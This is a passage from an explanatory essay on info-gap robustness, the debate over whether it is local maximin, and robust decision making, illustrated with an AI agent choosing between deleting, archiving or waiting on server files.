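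Ben-Haim also defines a second measure, opportuneness, for decision makers who hope for an unusually good result. Opportuneness is the smallest h at which some value in the set would yield a windfall payoff r_w, set well above the requirement, so a lower number is better. For a windfall of 95, the opportuneness of deleting is 0.015, because the payoff reaches 95 if the true share is 0.005. Archiving and waiting can never yield 95, so their opportuneness is infinite. Robustness and opportuneness can favour different actions, as they do here at a requirement of 50. An agent whose purpose is to limit damage would use robustness.

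### The requirement decides how cautious the agent is

The curves for Delete and Archive cross where (80 − r_c)/1000 = (58 − r_c)/100, at a requirement of about 55.6. Deleting is the most robust action above that point, up to 80. Archiving is most robust between 10 and 55.6, and waiting is most robust at 10 or below. For requirements of −40 or less, archiving is also good enough at every possible share, so it ties with waiting and the agent needs another way to choose.

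Ben-Haim calls this change of choice preference reversal. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) states, "One's preference between alternatives depends on what one needs." Its example is an "innovation dilemma", in which a new technology promises better results than the existing one but is much less well understood. If the existing technology reliably meets the need, there is no reason to switch. If it clearly does not, the new one may be the only way to meet it. *Info-Gap Economics* proves that, for sets that grow evenly in both directions and a payoff that is linear in the unknown, the curves of two options cross only if the one that looks better on the estimate is also more sensitive to error. Deleting meets this condition, since it looks better by 22 points and is ten times as sensitive.

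Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan (2012), in *Using Information-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resources Planning Under Severe Uncertainty*, found such reversals in a study of water supply in south-west England. The requirement came from the water company's promise to ban garden hoses no more than once in 20 years. To measure robustness, they made all the uncertain supply and demand figures worse together and recorded how far each plan could go before it broke the promise. Some plans that did worse than others under small errors did better under large ones, but only beyond the range of uncertainty that the industry's standard method examined. The same reversal occurs in the server example. With an error of one percentage point, deleting guarantees 70 and archiving 57, but with an error of five points, deleting guarantees 30 and archiving 53.

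For an unattended agent, preference reversal means that whoever sets the requirement largely decides how cautious the agent will be. An owner who wants as much space as possible might set it at 75. The agent would then delete the files, because deleting is the only action with any robustness, even though an error of more than half a percentage point in the estimate would make it fall short of the requirement. Raising the requirement from 10 to 11 reduces the robustness of waiting from unlimited to zero, and the agent archives the files without asking anybody. Under maximin, the agent's caution depended in the same way on the choice of uncertainty set.

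Ben-Haim writes in the lecture notes that the theory "does not determine a unique 'rational decision'" and describes robustness as a tool for evaluating and exploring options. He also suggests demanding a minimum robustness, a safeguard that a designer could automate. If the owner demands at least 0.05, the agent may delete only when the requirement is 30 or less, and archive only when it is 53 or less. At a requirement of 60, no action qualifies, and the agent should report that it cannot reliably do what the owner wants. The minimum prevents the deletion at 75, but the owner has to set a second number.

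### Chance of success and size of failure

An agent can use robustness to compare how likely actions are to succeed, even without knowing any probabilities. At a requirement of 50, deleting succeeds at any share up to 0.05 and archiving succeeds at any share up to 0.10. Archiving therefore succeeds whenever deleting does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution. Ben-Haim proves a general result of this kind for problems with a single unknown, where the payoff moves in only one direction as the unknown increases. This is the best argument for using robustness in the server example, because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the estimate or on any assumption about how likely large errors are.

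The result is harder to obtain when there are several unknowns. Ben-Haim then has to assume that the sets capture enough about how the unknowns vary to make the errors of different actions comparable on one scale. The result also often fails when the requirement has both an upper and a lower limit, because moving the outcome away from one limit moves it towards the other. An agent that has to keep a server's load within a set range would face this problem.

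An action's robustness depends on whether its payoff reaches the requirement, not on how far it falls short. At a requirement of 57, the agent prefers deleting to archiving because deleting can tolerate an error of 0.023 and archiving only 0.01. But if somebody needs all the files, deleting loses 900 and archiving loses 40.

The weakness is clearer when the agent can also wipe the whole disk, with a payoff of 1010 − 2000u. Adding this option does not change the robustness of the other actions, so info-gap robustness avoids the menu effects of minimax regret. But at a requirement of 50, wiping the disk has a robustness of 0.46, compared with 0.08 for archiving, so the agent wipes the disk. The large expected gain leaves room for a large error in the estimate before the payoff drops below 50. Minimax regret also gives a bad result in this case, but the agent deletes the files rather than wiping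 the disk.

A second requirement can help if it concerns a different quantity. A lower requirement on the same payoff adds nothing, because any action that meets the higher one also meets it. Ben-Haim's notes allow several requirements and take an action's overall robustness to be the lowest of its robustness values. Suppose the owner also requires that the flagged files that matter and are permanently destroyed make up no more than 3 per cent of the whole batch. Deleting and wiping then have an overall robustness of 0.01, while archiving keeps its 0.08 because people can get the files back. The agent therefore archives, but only because someone listed irreversible loss as a separate concern.

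Another remedy is to measure how fast the shortfall grows as the estimate gets worse. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, choose the action with the lowest fragility. An action's fragility is the smallest number k such that its shortfall below the requirement is never more than k times the error in the estimate. With absolute error and a requirement of 50, k is about 92 for archiving, 969 for deleting and 1,061 for wiping the disk, so the agent archives. Among the original three actions, it would also archive at a requirement of 57, where info-gap robustness selects deletion. Above a requirement of 58, this protection disappears because archiving falls short even if the estimate is exactly right, so no k is large enough.

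### What a learned world model can supply

To use info-gap robustness, an agent needs an estimate, a distance and a requirement. This is less than full expected-payoff reasoning requires, because the agent does not need a probability for every error. Many AI agents learn a world model, which predicts what their actions will do. The model can supply the estimate and, with a way to value outcomes, the payoff of each action for different values of the unknown.

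A world model does not automatically supply a way to measure distance from its estimate. The difference between two neural networks' internal weights is a poor measure, because networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. For a model that outputs probabilities, Simeone describes sets containing every distribution within a given divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of the model's own. Simeone recommends this when the size of the deviation can be quantified, which an agent under deep uncertainty may be unable to do. Info-gap robustness does not need a maximum deviation, but it still needs a way to measure deviation.

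In the server example, absolute and fractional error give the same ranking because Delete and Archive depend on the same unknown. At a requirement of 50, their robustness is 0.03 and 0.08 in absolute terms, or 1.5 and 4 as fractions of the estimate, so archiving is more robust either way. The ranking can change when actions depend on different unknowns. Suppose that archiving instead yields 59 − 100v, where v is the share of files that the archive fails to return, and the agent estimates v at 0.05. Archiving then meets the requirement until v reaches 0.09, an absolute error of 0.04. This is more than the 0.03 for deleting, so an agent that measures absolute error archives. But it is only 80 per cent of the estimate, compared with 150 per cent for deleting, so an agent that measures fractional error deletes. An agent whose world model predicts thousands of quantities faces this problem for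 every pair of them.

Past errors can provide a common scale. Zhao and colleagues observe that a forecast alone, however accurate on average, does not show how large an error to prepare for. They use conformal calibration, which ranks the predictor's errors on earlier cases. Suppose the server agent has records of 99 earlier clean-ups, and the 95th smallest error in its estimates was 0.06. If the new server is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order in which the 100 cases arrived carries no information, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the new error is no larger than 0.06. Archiving would still meet a requirement of 50 with an error that large, because its robustness is 0.08. Deleting has a robustness of only 0.03, so the same error could make it miss the requirement.

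Without such records, the agent cannot tell from a robustness of 0.08 whether an error of 0.08 is rare or routine. Ben-Haim accepts that robustness does not measure how wrong the analyst actually is, and critics conclude that it is too local to deal with severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim's notes add the condition that the sets must, at some horizon, include a realistic description of the system. Sets that vary only the share u fail this condition if a delete command can follow a link into another folder, because no error in u, however large, represents that.

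The requirement has to come from outside the world model, because it depends on what people need. Regulators sometimes set it. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) notes that clean-up decisions commonly use a legal limit on pollutant concentration. Few file server owners have a comparable limit. Korteling and colleagues also criticise water planners for often setting the level of service before they know what the system can achieve and at what cost. They would rather it followed from that analysis. An owner who looked at the server's robustness curves might well accept a payoff of 30 instead of 55, because this raises the tolerable error for archiving from 3 percentage points to 28. An agent could make the same calculation alone, but would have no authority to decide that 30 was enough.

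The agent could try to learn the requirement from the owner's past decisions, but the requirement would then be another estimate. A small error in it can change what the agent does, since the choice switches from archiving to deleting between 55 and 57. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes writing the decision algorithm by hand and keeping it separate from the agent's knowledge, so that people know in advance how the agent will decide. In such a system, the requirement and the distance would be explicit settings that the owner could inspect. An agent built as one large neural network has no obvious place for them.

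A designer with good error records can set a reliability level instead of a requirement, though somebody still has to decide how often the agent may fail. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, each reliability level corresponds to a target payoff and vice versa. In the server example, 95 per cent reliability means preparing for errors of up to 0.06, and the highest payoff the agent can guarantee over that range is 52, by archiving. If the designer asked for less reliability and the matching error was only 0.01, the agent could guarantee 70 by deleting.

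## The dispute over info-gap: is it local, and is it maximin?

Ben-Haim originally presented info-gap theory as radically different from all existing theories of decision under uncertainty. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has disputed this since 2006 (e.g. Sniedovich 2022). He argues that info-gap robustness is a special case of maximin, and that it is local, meaning that it examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate that may be badly wrong. If info-gap is maximin, an agent that uses it might be as overcautious as one that uses maximin. If it is local, a high robustness could falsely reassure the agent.

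### Robustness as a maximin problem

In ordinary maximin, the agent chooses an action, and an imaginary opponent called Nature then chooses the future that is worst for that action. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, gets from there to info-gap by changing the agent's choice and its score. The agent now chooses an action a together with a horizon h, and Nature can choose any u within distance h of the estimate. The score is

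σ(a, h, u) = h if w(a, u) ≥ r_c, and −∞ otherwise.

The agent wants a large h, because h is its score, but a larger h also gives Nature more values to choose from. While every value in the set meets the requirement, the lowest possible score is h. Once the set contains a value that does not, Nature chooses it and the score drops to −∞. The best score for action a is therefore the largest h at which the whole set meets the requirement, which is how Ben-Haim defines robustness:

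ĥ(a, r_c) = max over h ≥ 0 of [min over u in U(h, û) of σ(a, h, u)].

For the server, with a requirement of 50, the calculation looks like this.

| Horizon h | Highest share in the set | Delete: payoff there | Delete: lowest score | Archive: payoff there | Archive: lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.03 | 55 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 40 | −∞ | 54 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | −∞ | 50 | 0.08 |
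| 0.09 | 0.11 | −10 | −∞ | 49 | −∞ |

The best pair is archiving with a horizon of 0.08, the same answer as before. An earlier proof, in Sniedovich's *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), scores failure as 0 instead of −∞. Like Ben-Haim's definition, this version gives a robustness of zero to an action that falls short at the estimate itself.

Nature's options here depend on the agent's choice, whereas in an ordinary payoff table every action is evaluated against the same futures. Sniedovich regards this difference as a technicality, and it is easy to remove. If every u outside the agent's set scores h, Nature can choose from the full range without changing the lowest score.

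The proof is sound, and it refutes the argument that info-gap cannot be maximin because it has no worst case. The maximin form needs a worst case only within each set, not over all the sets together. But info-gap can still be less cautious than maximin applied to the original payoffs. Over the full range of shares, maximin selects waiting, while info-gap with a requirement of 50 selects archiving. Sniedovich also proves that the same rewriting works for any problem of maximising a quantity under a condition that must hold for every value in a set. This family includes both cautious and bold rules, so a designer learns little about an agent's behaviour from knowing that its rule belongs to it. The equivalence is useful in practice because algorithms for solving maximin problems can often compute robustness too (Ben-Haim 2010).

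### Why robustness is local

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, also equates info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, a measure mathematicians have used since the early 1960s. For a controlled machine with certain nominal settings, the radius of stability is the size of the largest ball around those settings in which the machine stays stable at every point. Sniedovich's *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory* derives info-gap robustness from this definition by replacing "stable" with "meets the requirement".

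Engineers use the radius of stability to study small disturbances around a value they have reason to trust. The calculation stops at the nearest failure, so nothing further away affects the result. Sniedovich proves that the same is true of info-gap. Once the full range of possible values extends slightly beyond the largest safe set, enlarging the range further does not change the robustness.

This can mislead an agent. Suppose the server agent has to fit the needed files from the flagged batch on a fast disk. It again estimates their share at 2 per cent, and it can choose between two plans. Under the upgrade plan, the disk holds up to 6 per cent of the batch, and the supplier automatically provides a much larger one if the share reaches 8 per cent. If the share is between 6 and 8 per cent, the disk overflows. Under the fixed plan, the disk holds up to 15 per cent and is not upgraded.

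| Plan | Fails when | Robustness | Part of the range from 0 to 1 where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | u is between 0.06 and 0.08 | 0.04 | 98% |
| Fixed | u is above 0.15 | 0.13 | 15% |

Info-gap ranks the fixed plan higher because the nearest share at which that plan fails is further from the estimate. This makes sense if the estimate is roughly right, since a true share of 0.07 would make the upgrade plan fail but not the fixed one. But if the estimate is little better than a guess, the agent has chosen a plan that fails over most of the range to avoid one that fails only in a narrow band.

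The ranking also depends on the estimate. With an estimate of 0.12, the upgrade plan's robustness is still 0.04, but the fixed plan's drops to 0.03, so the agent switches. Sniedovich gives a similar example in which an investor divides one unit of money between two securities and needs the total to be worth at least 10. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put three fifths of the money in the first security. If the estimates always add up to 30, raising the first from 10 to 20 changes the most robust choice from putting none of the money in the first security to putting all of it there. To make this dependence visible, Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* includes the estimate in the notation for robustness. A software agent could similarly report that a plan is "robust near 0.02" instead of just "robust".

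Ben-Haim replies that an info-gap model is not local, because it consists of a family of sets that usually grows without limit. The agent asks how wrong its estimate could be instead of assuming that it is right. This is a fair description of the question, but it does not answer Sniedovich's proof, because the calculation for each plan stops at the failure nearest the estimate, however far the sets grow. A local analysis can still cover a large range, though. With a requirement of 5, archiving the files is safe for any share up to 0.55, which is more than half the range.

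Sniedovich's objection is most serious when the estimate is poor, which is the case Ben-Haim built the theory for. Ben-Haim writes that info-gap is useful precisely when the best models and data are highly uncertain, and that people who understand a system well do not need it. Sniedovich concludes that its supporters cannot claim both that the uncertainty is severe and that the estimate is good enough to justify concentrating on its neighbourhood.

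Global measures also have problems. Sniedovich recommends finding the worst case over the whole range, but both disk plans fail somewhere, so a worst-case test that records only success or failure cannot separate them. Measuring the share of the range where each plan succeeds does separate them, but the result depends on the scale the agent uses. On a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, the upgrade plan succeeds on 96 per cent of the range and the fixed plan on 73 per cent, a much smaller gap than 98 to 15. The example therefore shows that info-gap ignores distant failures, but not that the upgrade plan is better. In practice, researchers treat local and global as two types of method, and Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) selected info-gap as the local one in *Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management*.

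### One choice, two explanations

Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice, by supposing that the agent had a suitable horizon of uncertainty in mind. *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) calls this the modeller's equivalence. But the agent cannot adjust its beliefs to fit the description, and two agents with the same beliefs can choose differently.

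Suppose the server agent believes its estimate could be off by up to 5 percentage points, and the owner needs a payoff of 57. Over that range, deleting guarantees 30 and archiving guarantees 53, so a maximin agent archives. Neither action guarantees 57. An info-gap agent compares how large the error can be before each action no longer guarantees 57, which is 2.3 points for deleting and 1 point for archiving, so it deletes. An observer who saw only the deletion could explain it as maximin over errors of up to 2 points, but the agent believes the error could be as large as 5 points.

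The two rules also need different information. If an agent has a definite requirement but no idea how large the error could be, it can use info-gap but not maximin on the payoffs. Ben-Haim is right about this, and Sniedovich's proof does not contradict him, because it concerns a different maximin problem in which the agent chooses the horizon.

Ben-Haim presents the difference in choices as an advantage of info-gap, because the agent picks the action that meets the need in more circumstances. This approach suits one of Ben-Haim's examples, an animal that must find enough food to survive the night and gains nothing from almost finding enough. It suits the server less well, because the size of the shortfall also matters there.

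### When more robustness means a better chance of success

Ben-Haim's strongest reply is a set of theorems relating robustness to probability. Robustness has the "proxy property" for two actions and a given requirement if the more robust action is always more likely to meet the requirement. Even when this property holds, the agent does not know the probability of success, which Ben-Haim notes might be very small.

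The main theorem covers problems with a single unknown number, where both actions' payoffs rise or both fall as that number increases. It would not cover a comparison between archiving and restoring an old backup, because restoring gets better as more of the files matter. The sets must also grow smoothly, and both actions must have positive, finite robustness. Under these conditions, the proxy property holds if and only if the sets and the true probabilities are "coherent". Roughly, the action with more room between the edge of the set and the point of failure must also be the one for which the unknown is less likely to pass that point.

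Coherence is automatic when neither the sets nor the probabilities depend on the action. This is why robustness reliably ranks deleting and archiving, which face the same unknown share. When each action has its own uncertainty, the agent needs a suitable scale for measuring errors. Suppose one action has a predicted payoff of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, another has 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and the requirement is 50. In raw points, the first can tolerate an error of 10 and the second an error of 30. In standard deviations, the figures are 2 and 1.5, so the ranking reverses. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the second ranking is right, because the actions succeed with probabilities of 97.7 and 93.3 per cent. Ben-Haim proves that this kind of rescaling also works for other families of distributions, so the agent does not have to know which family applies, though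 it does have to know the two standard deviations or something equivalent.

The theorems do not apply to the disk plans, because the upgrade plan fails in the middle of the range and succeeds on both sides. Ben-Haim explains in an appendix that when each action succeeds at some values where the other fails, their ranking by robustness gives no information about their ranking by probability of success. The disk plans' outcomes differ only between 0.06 and 0.08, where only the fixed plan succeeds, and above 0.15, where only the upgrade plan succeeds. The fixed plan is therefore more likely to succeed if the true share is more likely to be between 0.06 and 0.08 than above 0.15.

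Ben-Haim argues that the condition of a single unknown is less restrictive than it looks, because an analyst can combine many unknowns into one number, such as the final payoff. This works mathematically, but the combined number usually behaves differently for each action, so coherence is no longer automatic. Ben-Haim suggests that an agent could find coherent sets by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities, because animals and firms whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often, even if they don't know why. This is plausible for an animal that looks for food every day, but it offers little help to an agent whose worst failures are rare, since the agent would need many of them to learn from.

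Ben-Haim published a journal version of the theorems in *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (2014) and still covers the proxy property in a lecture, *The Optimizer's Curse* (2024). Sniedovich's proofs do not contradict the theorems. Robustness ranks actions by their chance of success in the problems the theorems cover, but it may not do so in other problems.

### Robustness as a form of precaution

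The philosopher Jan Sprenger defends info-gap on more modest grounds in *Environmental Risk Analysis* (2012), which asks what the precautionary principle in environmental law requires. Sprenger rejects the reading that an agent should always prefer the action less likely to end in catastrophe, citing Martin Peterson's proof that such rules conflict with basic principles of rational choice. These rules forbid accepting a slightly higher chance of disaster in return for a much higher chance of a good result. Sprenger suggests understanding precaution as robustness. Where several models compete, a precautionary conclusion should hold across models with different structures. Where only one reasonable model exists, the case for an action should still hold if the model's assumptions change.

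Sprenger illustrates the single-model case with the Sumatran rhino. In 1987 conservation scientists compared moving the animals, breeding them in captivity and creating a new reserve. Captive breeding had the highest expected utility, and the authorities adopted it, with disastrous results. In 2005 Helen Regan, Ben-Haim and others reanalysed the decision with info-gap. They found that captive breeding was best only if the estimates were nearly right, and that a new reserve was better if the errors could be larger.

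Sprenger reproduces simplified figures that make the reason clear.

| Option | Poaching (probability 0.1) | Loss of habitat (0.3) | Demographic accidents (0.5) | Disease (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the animals | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.086 |
| New reserve | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.086 |
| Captive breeding | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.159 |

More than half of captive breeding's expected utility comes from the poaching column, and it does worst against demographic accidents, such as a run of deaths or too few births in a small population. Its lead shrinks if those accidents are more likely than the scientists thought.

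Info-gap did reveal a mistake here that expected utility missed, but this is one example, and the analysts already knew the outcome. Maximin over the same four threats would also have rejected captive breeding, whose lowest utility is 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the others. Minimax regret would have selected it, because the 0.6 lost in the poaching column by rejecting it is larger than the 0.04 lost in the accidents column by choosing it.

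Sprenger agrees with Sniedovich that info-gap is local and depends on the quality of the first estimate, and says the method would be clearly inadequate if that estimate were grossly mistaken. The defence is therefore that info-gap improves on trusting the estimate completely. Sprenger's advice about competing models could reduce the remaining danger from a bad estimate. An agent that could estimate the share independently from two sources, for instance access logs and a sample of owners' replies, could calculate robustness around each estimate. If the estimates were 0.02 and 0.12, they would lead to different disk plans, and the agent would know that its choice depended on which source it trusted.

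### What the estimate has to be worth

Some users of info-gap have tried to justify its focus on the estimate by adding an assumption. In a 2009 paper on flood risk, Jim Hall and Harvey assumed that "values of u become increasingly unlikely as they diverge from û". Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes this and a milder version from 2010, in which Hine and Hall assumed that the true value would be clustered to some extent around the estimate. Sniedovich objects that neither assumption is part of the theory. Ben-Haim's own account supports the objection, because he says that info-gap sets imply nothing about which of their members are more likely.

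Making this assumption means accepting that the agent needs some knowledge of likelihood to justify starting from the estimate. The assumption is also too weak. In the first three rows below, shares become less likely the further they are above the estimate of 0.02. The last row treats all shares as equally likely.

| Distribution of the true share | Chance that the upgrade plan fails | Chance that the fixed plan fails |
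|---|---|---|
| Above the estimate by 5 percentage points on average (exponential) | 15% | 7% |
| Above the estimate by 10 percentage points on average (exponential) | 12% | 27% |
| Most likely at 0.02, falling in a straight line to zero at 1 | 4% | 74% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2% | 85% |

Info-gap selects the fixed plan every time, but that plan is safer only in the first row. To tell which plan is safer, the agent has to know how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger, not just that they do. A proof about robustness can't provide that information. If the agent has good records of past errors, it can estimate the chance of failure directly and has less need for info-gap.

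An agent without such records can at least keep searching past the nearest failure. For the disk plans, it would find that one fails between 6 and 8 per cent and the other fails everywhere above 15 per cent. It could then tell the owner both facts, or look for a third plan, such as asking the supplier to provide the larger disk at 6 per cent instead of 8.

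## Robust decision making: the procedure and the norm behind it

Robust decision making (RDM) searches systematically for distant failures by testing strategies in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. Researchers at RAND developed the method around 2000, and *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) presented it as a way to plan over the very long term.

The method reflects a distrust of forecasts. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, cite a yearly survey in which US economists give a 90 per cent range for the next year's growth. Actual growth fell outside the range in 6 of the 18 years from 1993 to 2010, about three times as often as a 90 per cent range implies. Kalra and colleagues prefer to test plans under many assumptions and look for agreement on what to do, whereas planners usually try to agree on assumptions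 first and then calculate the best plan. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

An RDM study goes through these steps:

1. Analysts and their clients choose some strategies to compare, a range for each uncertain quantity, a measure of success, and a simulation model that connects them.
2. The analysts simulate every strategy in a large number of futures.
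3. They score each run, either by its regret or by whether the result meets a threshold.
4. They search the results for the conditions under which each strategy fails, which is called scenario discovery.
5. They revise the strategies or add new ones and return to step 2, until the improvements become small or the analysis costs too much.

### Carbon taxes and subsidies

In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) used an early form of the method to ask whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for low-emission energy. In standard economic theory, a tax alone is more efficient unless markets fail in some way. A subsidy might still help if early users bring down the cost of a new technology or show others how well it works, but nobody knew how strong these effects were.

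Their model contains many energy users, who choose between technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The users differ in their preferences and attitudes to risk, and learn about new technologies by asking each other. The model has more than 40 parameters. Robalino and Lempert gave each uncertain parameter a plausible range instead of assigning probabilities. They also required the model to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and did not let any technology grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 20 years. A genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly varying and recombining its best candidates, found 1,611 combinations of parameter values that met these conditions. The emissions these combinations implied for the coming century differed by more than a factor of ten.

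Both policies could change over time. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 per cent a year, but went back to $100 if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy ended once low-emission technologies had half the market, or after 15 years if they had not reached a fifth of it.

To keep the comparison manageable, Robalino and Lempert used a statistical analysis of the 1,611 combinations to find the four parameters that most affected the spread of low-emission technology. They added the damage from climate change as a fifth, and compared the policies on a grid of values for these five, with everything else held at its average. They scored each policy by its regret, measured in world economic output up to 2045. A subsidy alone was never workable. The tax alone did better than the combination when users were much alike, learned little from each other and gained little from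 falling costs, and the combination did better otherwise.

Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only at this point, when they asked how likely the favourable conditions would have to be for a government to prefer the combination. They found that odds of about 1 to 2 were enough. An agent's owner can also work backwards from a choice to the probability that would justify it. In the server example, deleting has a higher expected payoff than archiving only if the chance that the scanning tool misread the logs is below about 5 per cent. The owner may be able to judge whether the chance is above or below 5 per cent without being able to estimate it precisely.

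Finally, they searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for cases that contradicted their conclusion. The tax alone also performed better when there was no learning, when there was little learning and users had identical preferences, and when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. The first two exceptions fit the pattern they had already found, but the third was new, and the five-parameter grid could not have revealed it. They acknowledge that such a search cannot rule out further exceptions, and that their model of how users learn from each other almost certainly represents real networks poorly.

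### One round on the server

In the server example, the payoff formulas can be the simulation model, and the futures can be 1,000 evenly spaced values of u, the share of flagged files that somebody needs. A common RDM score is the proportion of futures in which an action does well enough.

| Action | Requirement 0, u from 0 to 1 | Requirement 50, u from 0 to 1 | Requirement 50, u from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
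| Delete | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Archive | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Wait and ask | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Waiting is the most robust action when the requirement is 0, and archiving is the most robust when it is 50. If the agent can rule out shares above 0.2, the percentages for Delete and Archive at a requirement of 50 become five times as high, but their order stays the same.

Analysts then use scenario discovery to find where the failures are, often with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies* (2015) traces to work by Friedman and Fisher in 1999. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) also applied PRIM to clinical data to find subgroups with unusual outcomes. PRIM starts with a box that contains every simulated future. It considers cutting a thin slice, often 5 per cent of the futures, from the top or bottom of the range of each uncertain quantity, and makes the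 cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. It repeats this until the box reaches a minimum size, then tries adding thin slices back in case an earlier cut removed too much. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut does little harm.

At a requirement of 0, deleting fails in 90 per cent of the futures. PRIM's first cut removes futures in which somebody needs less than 0.05 of the files, which raises the proportion of failures in the box to 94.7 per cent. The second cut raises the box's lower edge to 0.0975 and the proportion of failures to 99.7 per cent. The agent can report that deleting fails when somebody needs more than about a tenth of the files.

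With a single unknown, we can read this off the formula, so PRIM is more useful when failures depend on several unknowns. Suppose the archive loses a share z of the files, and losing a needed file does as much harm as deleting it. Archiving then yields 60 − 100u − 900uz. If u ranges from 0 to 0.2 and z from 0 to 1, archiving falls below 0 in about 38 per cent of futures, mostly where u and z are both high. Two possible boxes describe these failures.

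| Box | Futures in the box where archiving fails | Share of all failures that the box contains |
|---|---|---|
| u above 0.11 and z above 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| u above 0.08 and z above 0.3 | 84% | 94% |

The smaller box gives no false alarms but misses four failures in ten. Analysts use judgement to choose between such boxes, and they also prefer descriptions that are easy to explain. An agent that used the box to decide when to stop and test the archive would do better with the larger one, since an unnecessary test usually does less harm than losing files.

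The box for Delete shows that deleting goes wrong when the share is above a tenth, so the agent could check the share before acting. Suppose we add a new action in which the agent checks a sample of the files, which lowers its payoff by 5, and then takes whichever of the three original actions is best. If the check is accurate, the new action's regret is 5 in every future. At a requirement of 0, it never fails, and neither does waiting, but at the estimated share of 0.02 it yields 75, while waiting yields 10.

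Checking is never the best action in any single future, because an agent that already knew the share could skip the check and save the 5. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) describes this as typical of robust policies, which are seldom optimal in any one future. The payoff they give up is known as the price of robustness. With a requirement of 50, this loss makes checking look worse than archiving, because checking succeeds in only 5 per cent of futures. When the share is between 0.05 and 0.1, archiving yields 50 to 55, and subtracting 5 for the check takes the result below 50.

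The constant regret of 5 also depends on the check being accurate. If somebody needs a tenth of the files, a random sample of 20 has about a 12 per cent chance of including none of them. An agent that then deleted the batch would get −5, a regret of 55. A check that relied on the same access logs as the scanning tool could be worse, because it would repeat the tool's mistakes and make the agent more confident in them.

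### What an agent would need to run it alone

In a 2006 paper, Lempert and others at RAND wrote that "RDM does not determine the best strategy" (quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad). RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. Kalra and colleagues count this as an advantage because the decision stays with the decision makers, not analysts. The designer of an unattended agent would have to decide in advance what people normally decide during the study.

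According to Bartholomew and Kwakkel, a measure of robustness generally needs a list of options, one or more outcomes to measure, and a set of futures. The designer also has to decide whether to judge each result on its own or against the other options, how much weight to give extreme futures, and how to combine the results into one number. In the server example, these choices can determine whether the agent waits, archives or checks. The agent also needs rules for when to stop searching and which surviving option to take.

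Generating new strategies is harder to automate. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compare three variants of RDM that use algorithms to do it. Many-objective RDM searches for good strategies in one reference future, then tests them in many others. A multi-scenario version repeats the search in futures where the first strategies failed. Many-objective robust optimisation includes robustness in the search from the start by scoring each candidate over a set of futures. All three can only combine actions that the designer has put into the model. For example, an algorithm that varies how many files to delete or archive can't produce a strategy that involves checking a sample of them.

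The same limit applies to futures. Lempert and colleagues expect participants to keep adding information that defines new futures, because nobody can tell beforehand which factors will matter. An agent that simulates with its own world model gets no such information unless it asks someone, so it could still overlook the link to another folder.

### Robust satisficing as a rule of choice

RDM's developers give advice about the final choice, although the method does not require it. Lempert and colleagues define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad treat this as a proposed norm, robust satisficing, which tells decision makers to prefer actions that are good enough over a wide range of possibilities to actions that are best in one. They examine whether the norm is defensible as a rule for rational choice.

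Their case for it starts from an objection to acting on a best guess. A policy that is best under one set of estimated probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence allows equally well. The philosopher John Broome, by contrast, advises policymakers who lack solid probabilities for climate change to estimate them as well as they can and maximise expected value. In the earlier case of ambiguity, the server agent knew only that the average share of needed files was between 1 and 10 per cent. If the average is 1 per cent, deleting has an expected payoff of 90 and archiving 59. If it is 10 per cent, deleting has an expected payoff of 0 and archiving 50. If an expected payoff of 50 is good enough, archiving is satisfactory over the whole range, while deleting is satisfactory only for averages up to 5 per cent, so robust satisficing selects archiving.

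Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar objection to several established rules for sets of probabilities. One rule permits any action that is best under at least one distribution, so it would permit deletion. Another chooses the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest, so only the distribution least favorable to each action counts. A third permits only actions that are best under every distribution, so it would often permit nothing. They compare the set to a committee and argue that these rules let one or two members overrule the rest. Robust satisficing takes account of how many members find an action acceptable.

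### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

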